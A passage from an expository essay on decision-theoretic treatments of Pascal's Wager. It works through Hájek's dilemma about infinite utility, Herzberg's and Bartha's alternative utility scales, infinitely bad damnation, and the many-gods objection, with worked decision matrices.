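Bartha considers this reply and sides with Hájek. He distinguishes a practically unsurpassable utility, which no possible outcome exceeds, from a logically unsurpassable one, which no other utility exceeds. The reply makes salvation unsurpassable only in the practical sense. Bartha thinks this is unfaithful to Pascal, for whom the value of salvation was absolutely infinite. He also asks why human utility should stop at an arbitrary number such as ω when a better one, ω + 1, is available.

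The second reason assumes what Wenmackers questions, but examples can support it. Suppose two people are saved and have the same afterlife, but one had a hard life on earth and the other a pleasant one. The second person has had everything the first had, plus some earthly pleasure. In another example, from Herzberg, a saved person would be even better off if the people she loves were saved too. So there seem to be states slightly better than salvation alone.

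ω² is another matter. It would have to represent a reward beside which salvation was worth as little as a dollar is beside salvation. Hájek supplies the number but does not describe the reward, and here Wenmackers's doubt seems reasonable. The examples of slightly better states are also awkward for Hájek's own reading. If the salvation of her family really would make a saved person better off, then ∞ + 1 = ∞ is a poor description of her situation, whatever Pascal believed.

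The objection that God could have created a third kind of value has a similar difficulty. The extended real numbers are the real numbers together with ∞ and −∞, so ∞ is the largest of them. But we could define a longer scale with a value above ∞ and ask why God did not create a reward worth that much. If the possibility of a longer scale counts against the two-part version, it counts against ∞ as well.

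Hájek responds to both Rota and Wenmackers in the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He says that number systems in which adding one to infinity makes a difference still conflict with Pascal's explicit statement that it makes none. This is a fair point about Pascal's mathematics, but it leaves open whether salvation could still be the best reward on a scale that has larger numbers.

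### Which commitment to give up

Jackson and Rogers describe two endless heavens that are equally pleasant. We have a 0.000001 chance of reaching the first and a 0.999999 chance of reaching the second, and in each case the alternative is annihilation. Anyone should prefer the second gamble, although both have an expected utility of ∞. In another example, one heaven repeats a moderately good moment for ever, such as a decent meal, and the other repeats one of the most joyful moments of a person's life. The second heaven is clearly better, but a simple calculation again gives both a utility of ∞.

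Hájek and Jackson describe the resulting choice as one between the claim that a 0.9 chance of infinite utility is better than a 0.1 chance and the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. Jackson and Rogers find the first much more plausible, so they would give up the second if they had to choose.

But a person can consistently believe that nothing is better than salvation and that a good chance of it is better than a poor one. Schlesinger's rule, which is to make the infinite prize as probable as possible, is consistent with both beliefs. They conflict only when we try to derive both from a single number for salvation, using ordinary arithmetic. The decent meal example shows that endless pleasures can differ in value, but Pascal could reply that an eternity of decent meals is not salvation, since he promised an infinitely happy life.

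### Herzberg's scale

Herzberg doubts that Pascal was committed to reflexivity under addition. Pascal follows his remark about unity by saying that the finite becomes nothing in the presence of the infinite. Herzberg takes this to explain that the remark means a finite amount is nothing *compared with* an infinite one. That is true of ω, since 1/ω is infinitesimal. He also points to passages in the Gospel of Matthew that call some people least and others great in the kingdom of heaven. If the saved receive unequal rewards, some could have received more.

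Herzberg admits he can only speculate about Pascal's view of such a hierarchy, because Pascal wrote almost nothing about it. Herzberg's reading of the remark about unity is possible but strained, since "adds nothing" is a stronger claim than "adds comparatively little". The passages from Matthew are better evidence, at least if a higher rank in heaven makes a person better off.

Herzberg then sets these doubts aside and constructs a utility with the combination that Hájek thought unobtainable. His scale contains the real numbers, a top value I for salvation, and a value qI for every probability q between 0 and 1. Each qI is greater than every real number, and a larger q gives a larger value. Adding a real number to any of these infinite values leaves it unchanged. For our doubter, the expected utilities are:

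- wagering for God: 0.01I
- tossing a coin: 0.005I
- wagering against God: 9.95

So I + 1 = I, as Pascal's remark requires, but ½I is less than I, so the coin toss no longer ties with wagering for God. Herzberg avoids the proof that 1 = 0 by giving up ordinary arithmetic. On his scale, we cannot subtract I from itself, and even I + I is undefined. Hájek was therefore wrong to be pessimistic about finding such a utility.

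The scale gives the same value to some gambles that the doubter should not rank equally. For example, two gambles might each give her a half chance of salvation, but if she misses it, the first gives her 10 and the second gives her 1. She prefers 10 to 1, so she should prefer the first gamble, yet both are worth ½I on the scale. To justify using the scale, Herzberg proves a theorem that assumes the agent is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation, so that f1, f2 and f3 are equal.

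He defends this assumption on religious grounds, arguing that peace of mind and the company of other believers may make up for the sacrifices of a religious life, and that God may leave unbelievers alone. Some believers would agree, but our doubter, who values a religious life without God at 1 and an irreligious one at 10, would not. Herzberg prefers infinite hyperreal numbers, which do not require the assumption but allow outcomes better than salvation.

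### Infinitely bad damnation

In *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2018) reviews twelve reformulations of the argument, each changing either the matrix or the decision rule. He finds all twelve formally valid but notes significant departures from Pascal's reasoning. One reformulation keeps ∞ as the value of salvation, so that nothing can improve on it, and gives damnation a value of −∞. In our doubter's matrix, −∞ replaces the 5 for wagering against God if God exists.

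| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
| Toss a coin | undefined | 5.5 | undefined |
| Wager against God | −∞ | 10 | −∞ |

If God exists, the coin toss gives her half of ∞ plus half of −∞. That sum is undefined in the extended real numbers, so the toss no longer has the same expected utility as wagering for God. Jackson and Rogers also start from a matrix with −∞ for unbelief, but they count only the heads outcome, so they give the toss an infinite expected utility.

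This version seems to escape the dilemma, because ∞ is reflexive under both operations but the coin toss does not tie. But the argument's validity depends on how we read the third premise, which requires the act with maximum expected utility. If that means the act with the highest expected utility among those that have one, the doubter must wager for God. On the stricter reading that Hájek used in his 2024 argument about deliberation, nothing is greater than an undefined quantity, so no act beats the coin toss.

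The problem is worse if the doubter might lapse. Suppose she resolves to live religiously and thinks she has a 0.9 chance of keeping to it until death. Her resolution combines a chance of ∞ with a chance of −∞, so its expected utility is undefined too. The same is true of an evening at the pub if it has some chance of leading to a religious life. This version of the wager therefore gives her no guidance about a course of action unless she is certain how it will end.

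Hájek and Jackson also raise a textual objection. Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect, but −∞ is as far below zero as ∞ is above it. Some commentators, including Michael Martin, have nevertheless read Pascal as threatening infinitely bad damnation. Surreal numbers could represent the difference, for example with salvation at ω and damnation at −ω/2, but then a better salvation would again be possible.

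In their chapter for the Blackwell *Companion to Pascal*, Hájek and Jackson say that the choice among these versions depends partly on one's aim. Those who want to preserve Pascal's intentions have reason to keep ∞, while those who want the best argument for wagering may care less about his theology. Hájek's 2003 paper put fidelity to Pascal first.

Rota proposes a version that avoids the dilemma by not using numerical utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent judges that salvation is much better than wagering against a God who exists, and that a religious life without God is at most slightly worse than an irreligious one. Hájek thinks this approach seems faithful to Pascal's theology. But Rota again requires a probability of at least one half, so the argument does not apply to our doubter.

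## Bartha's answer: measuring utilities by comparison

Bartha accepts that Hájek's dilemma defeats any theory that gives each outcome a single number. In 2007 he proposed that decision theorists record only how outcomes compare with one another, instead of valuing each one separately. A rational person still maximises an expected value, but that value is now a ratio.

### Relative utility

Utility scales, like temperature scales, have no natural zero or unit, but some ratios are the same on every scale. The step from 10°C to 30°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit. Bartha's relative utility is a ratio of this kind. It compares outcome A with outcome B, measuring both from a base-point Z that is no better than either:

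U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)]

Suppose our doubter gives Z a utility of 0. Wagering against God is worth 10 to her if there is no God and 5 if there is one, so the second outcome has a utility of 5/10 = ½ relative to the first. This means she is indifferent between the 5 for sure and a gamble with a half chance of the 10 and a half chance of Z. If Z were worth −10, the relative utility would rise to 15/20 = ¾, because she would want a better chance of the 10 before risking something so bad.

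We can also define the ratio from her choices alone, without any utilities to divide. To compare a better outcome A with a worse outcome B, we offer her a gamble on A with Z as the fallback, and lower the chance of A until she would rather have B for sure. If this happens at a chance of α, then U(A, B; Z) = 1/α and U(B, A; Z) = α. For some pairs it may never happen, however small the chance becomes. Then α is 0 and the relative utility of A is infinite:

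U(A, B; Z) = ∞ if every gamble that gives a positive chance of A, and Z otherwise, is at least as good as getting B for certain.

Bartha points out that this definition of infinite value does not mention infinity. It describes a pattern of choices, which is the kind of interpretation he found missing for surreal utilities.

### Four axioms kept and one dropped

The standard justification for maximising expected utility rests on five axioms about preferences:

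- **Ordering:** the agent can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive.
- **Better prizes:** replacing a prize with a better one, at the same chances, improves a gamble.
- **Better chances:** if two gambles have the same two prizes, the one with the greater chance of the better prize is better.
- **Compound gambles:** if a gamble's prizes are themselves gambles, only the overall chances of the final prizes matter.
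- **Continuity:** given three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Bartha keeps the first four and drops continuity, which Pascal's followers violate. The original wager also violates better chances, because it ranks all positive chances of salvation equally. It violates better prizes too, because what the agent receives if she misses salvation makes no difference.

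Bartha uses the four remaining axioms to prove that exactly one relative utility function with the properties of a ratio fits the agent's preferences. He also proves that the relative utility of a gamble is its expected relative utility, so we can calculate it as before, by multiplying each outcome's relative utility by its probability and adding the results.

### Measuring against salvation

Salvation has a utility of 1 relative to itself. Every worldly outcome has a utility of 0 relative to salvation, assuming that the doubter prefers any chance of salvation to any worldly good. Her matrix is then:

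| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering for God is the best act, and the coin toss is exactly half as good. If she thinks a religious resolution has only a 0.9 chance of lasting until death, making one has an expected relative utility of 0.009, still far above that of an evening at the pub.

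We could instead measure everything against the happy secular outcome, the irreligious life in a godless world that she values at 10. With Z at 0, the matrix becomes:

| | God exists (0.01) | God does not exist (0.99) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 0.1 | ∞ |
| Toss a coin | ∞ | 0.55 | ∞ |
| Wager against God | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 |

Now the coin toss ties with wagering for God again. Bartha uses a theorem to justify picking the first table, which gives the answer he wants. Under the theorem, an optimal act must rank first, or tie for first, whichever outcome in the matrix we measure against. Wagering for God meets this condition in both tables. The coin toss ties in the second but loses in the first, so it is not optimal.

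The theorem also shows that we need only one table, provided we measure against the best outcome. Measuring against a different outcome is like changing units. To convert the first table's totals for wagering for God and the coin toss into secular units, we multiply them by the utility of salvation relative to the secular outcome, which is ∞. Both 0.01 × ∞ and 0.005 × ∞ are ∞, so the difference between the totals disappears. Acts that tie for top against the best outcome also tie against every other outcome, so converting can't introduce a difference between them.

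The first table treats all worldly goods as equal. Howard Sobel criticised an earlier proposal by Richard Swinburne on similar grounds, arguing that no bounded scale could adequately represent Pascal's comparisons. Bartha replies that the second table preserves the differences among worldly goods.

Those differences can still matter when two acts offer the same chance of salvation. A gamble that gives a half chance of salvation and 10 otherwise has a relative utility of ½, and so does one that gives a half chance of salvation and 1 otherwise. Herzberg's scale also ranks them equally, but Bartha's axioms still require the doubter to prefer the first gamble. When acts tie, Bartha eliminates any that another dominates, then recalculates from a new base-point if several remain.

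### Has the dilemma gone away?

Relative utility makes salvation reflexive under addition but not under multiplication, a combination Hájek could not find. A half chance of salvation has a utility of ½ relative to salvation, so salvation is not reflexive under multiplication. Salvation's utility relative to any worldly good is ∞, and ∞ + 1 is no greater than ∞, so it is still reflexive under addition.

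The theory can accommodate small improvements on salvation. Suppose the doubter would rather be saved after a pleasant life than after a hard one, but would not risk her salvation at all to get the pleasant life. The pleasant version then has a utility of exactly 1 relative to the hard one, even though she prefers it, in keeping with Pascal's remark that adding unity to infinity does not increase it. But this means a ratio of 1 does not show that salvation is unsurpassed.

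Bartha admits that a purely technical answer is not enough, and considers the objection that some further reward might be infinitely better than salvation, and another infinitely better than that. Salvation would then be one level in an endless series, as it was in Hájek's four repairs. He replies that his theory describes only relations between outcomes, so it does not fix how many levels of value there are or place salvation on a scale that continues above it. Even if there are many infinite jumps in value, we can consistently suppose that salvation is at the top of the last one.

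This reply removes one of Hájek's two complaints. If salvation isn't assigned a number like ω, nobody can ask why it isn't worth ω + 1 instead. But Hájek also asked why God could not have created a better reward, and relative utilities don't answer that question because it is about outcomes. In a note, Bartha allows that God's own happiness might be infinitely greater than human salvation, but says that Pascal needs salvation to be the best thing only for humans. This is close to Rota's reply, and a defender of the surreal wager could say much the same. Bartha rejected a similar defence of that wager, partly because it left larger numbers on the scale. His own theory avoids the larger numbers, but it assumes that salvation is the best outcome without explaining why.

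### What the agent must already prefer

Pascal inferred that any chance of salvation outweighs all worldly goods because salvation is infinitely valuable. On Bartha's definition, calling salvation infinitely valuable just means that any chance of it outweighs those goods. Bartha therefore concedes that the argument starts by assuming that wagering for God is better. He says the argument has "no grip whatsoever" on people who do not already have Pascal's preferences, and he admits that such an attachment to salvation might look fanatical. In his version, Pascal has to rationalise his own preferences, not persuade everyone else.

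Suppose the doubter would exchange the happy secular outcome for a gamble between salvation and Z only if the chance of salvation were at least one in a million. Salvation's utility relative to the secular outcome is then 1,000,000, which is large but finite. If p is 0.01, she should still wager for God. If p were one in a billion, wagering for God would have an expected relative utility of about 0.1 and wagering against God about 1, so she should wager against. Nothing in Bartha's theory implies that a threshold of one in a million is irrational.

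Even the answer to the coin toss comes from the axioms. If an agent prefers wagering for God to wagering against, the better-chances axiom requires her to prefer wagering for God outright to a gamble between the two. The calculation represents this preference but gives no new reason for it. Someone who doubts that chances should matter when the prize is infinite will reject the axiom.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine treats the concession partly as an advantage. If the wager rationalises religious beliefs and preferences instead of coercing an unreceptive audience, it is less open to the charge of being mercenary. The concession also applies beyond Bartha's version. Whenever utilities represent preferences, a person who assigns ∞ to salvation must already care about it in an extraordinary way. The argument can still help someone who has such preferences but has not noticed that her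 own probability of 0.01 makes a religious life a gamble on salvation.

### Rival gods

In the original calculation, every god who offers an infinite reward gives wagering for him an infinite expected utility. Suppose the doubter gives Pascal's God a probability of 0.01 and a rival 0.004, and each would save only his own followers. Assuming that the two heavens are equally good, the matrix is:

| | Pascal's God (0.01) | Rival god (0.004) | Neither (0.986) | Expected relative utility |
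|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for Pascal's God | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wager for the rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Wager against both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should wager for the more likely god. If the two were equally likely, she could wager for either, but wagering against both would still be the worst option. Bartha accepts that people will reach different verdicts. Someone who gives a high enough probability to a god who rewards atheists should be an atheist.

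This makes the wager depend on a comparison Pascal hoped to avoid. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, agrees that probabilities should decide between infinite prizes. On this view, a tiny probability that there is a god who saves only non-believers is not enough to defeat the wager.

But Duncan argues that a responsible agent has no grounds for thinking the Christian God more likely than this god who favours sceptics. The uncertainty that led Pascal to set aside proofs of God's existence applies equally to what God would reward. If the two gods are equally probable, Bartha's method gives belief and unbelief the same score. Many readers will reject Duncan's judgement about the probabilities, but they need evidence or argument about the gods to do so, and the original wager was supposed to work without any.

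Bartha later tried to constrain the probabilities themselves. His *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (2018) treats wagering as a process that someone repeats until her probabilities reach an equilibrium. Oppy's chapter *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* sets out the rule from an earlier, 2012 version. To update each god's probability, we multiply it by the expected relative utility of wagering for him, then divide by the average for all the wagers.

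Suppose someone gives probability ½ to a jealous god, who saves only his followers, and ½ to a very nice god, who saves everyone. Wagering for the jealous god brings salvation whichever god exists, so it scores 1, while wagering for the nice god brings salvation only if the nice god exists, so it scores ½. The jealous god's score is above the average of ¾, so his probability rises from ½ to ⅔, then to 6/7, and approaches 1. Bartha requires an acceptable set of probabilities to return to the same equilibrium after small changes, including the addition of a new god.

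Oppy replies with a jealous cartel, a group of gods who each reward anyone who wagers for any member. If a lone jealous god and two cartel members start with a probability of ⅓ each, the lone god falls to 1/5 after one revision and 1/17 after two. The cartel fails Bartha's test only because nothing restores the original division of probability between its members after a disturbance. Oppy sees no good reason to require this, and the division seems irrelevant to someone whom either member would save. He also imagines a god who rewards people for virtuously refusing to wager. The rule does not apply here, because refusing is not a wager for any god.

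### A better heaven

The two gods above offered equally good heavens. Bartha also imagines a god called Argle, who offers an endless life with a large but finite amount of happiness at every moment, and another called Bargle, who offers infinite happiness at every moment. Suppose the doubter gives Argle a probability of 0.01 and Bargle 0.0001. Her choice depends on how good Bargle's heaven is relative to Argle's, with a worldly life as the baseline.

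If Bargle's heaven is infinitely better, she must be willing to give up a guaranteed place in Argle's for a one-in-a-billion chance of Bargle's and an almost certain return to a finite life. Bartha thinks this preference is possible but less reasonable than its opposite, which he states as the Parallax Postulate: once an outcome is infinitely good from a given base-point, any better outcome has a utility of exactly 1 relative to it. The name comes from astronomy. As the earth moves round the sun, nearby stars shift against the background, but very distant stars show no shift relative to one another, even if one is much farther away.

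- **With the postulate,** both heavens count as 1, so Argle scores 0.01 and Bargle 0.0001. She should wager for Argle.
- **If Bargle's heaven is infinitely better,** Argle's counts as 0. Argle scores 0 and Bargle 0.0001, so she should wager for Bargle, whatever the two positive probabilities are.

Bartha says that the postulate is optional and offers it as a test of intuition. The test is demanding, because the doubter must refuse to exchange a guaranteed place in Argle's heaven for a 0.999999 chance of Bargle's, even though Bargle's may be incomparably better. Bartha treats an infinite ratio as the only real alternative, but his definition also allows finite ratios above 1. If the doubter would accept a one-in-ten chance of Bargle's heaven instead of a guaranteed place in Argle's, Argle's counts as 0.1 to Bargle's 1. Argle then scores 0.001 and still wins, but would lose if Bargle's probability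 rose above 0.001.

The base-point matters too. Bartha imagines an angelic being who already has a modest kind of immortality and will keep it if the gamble fails. This being risks much less than the doubter, so an infinite ratio is reasonable and the being should wager for Bargle. Relative utilities allow the answer to depend on what the agent has to lose, whereas a lexicographic theory with a third kind of value for Bargle's heaven would require everyone to choose Bargle.

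Relative utilities also help with infinitely bad damnation, which made the coin toss's expected utility undefined when damnation had a utility of −∞. The base-point Z can be no better than any outcome in the matrix, so damnation becomes Z. With the Parallax Postulate, salvation and all worldly outcomes count as 1, and damnation counts as 0. Wagering for God then scores 1, tossing a coin 0.995 and wagering against God 0.99. The order is the same without the postulate if salvation is infinitely better than worldly life, but the doubter must then prefer a tiny chance of heaven, and hell otherwise, to an ordinary life. Bartha admits that a series of ever worse hells would cause trouble for the postulate, because every higher level, including paradise, would be about equally attractive compared with the lowest hell.

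### Infinitesimals and Hájek's later use of the theory

Bartha excludes infinitesimal probabilities, partly for simplicity and partly because he thinks Pascal did. Oppy, who had argued for admitting them, counts this against the theory. Without the exclusion, Bartha's definition would leave some choices unsettled. A person may prefer every positive real-valued chance of salvation to a worldly good, but that does not determine whether she would prefer a chance of 1/ω. Oppy nevertheless considers Bartha's theory the best treatment of infinity available to the wager's supporters.

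Hájek has since used the theory himself. His 2018 chapter on the wager's validity includes an argument from relative utility, and the volume's index lists a relative decision table and the better-chances, better-prizes and continuity axioms on the same pages.

Adopting the theory means changing the third premise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek says that the premise is apparently false as it stands if we accept refinements of expected utility theory such as Bartha's ratios. He adds that a reformulated premise might serve Pascal's purposes. Bartha agrees that the premise must be replaced, and his new premise is that we should maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome.
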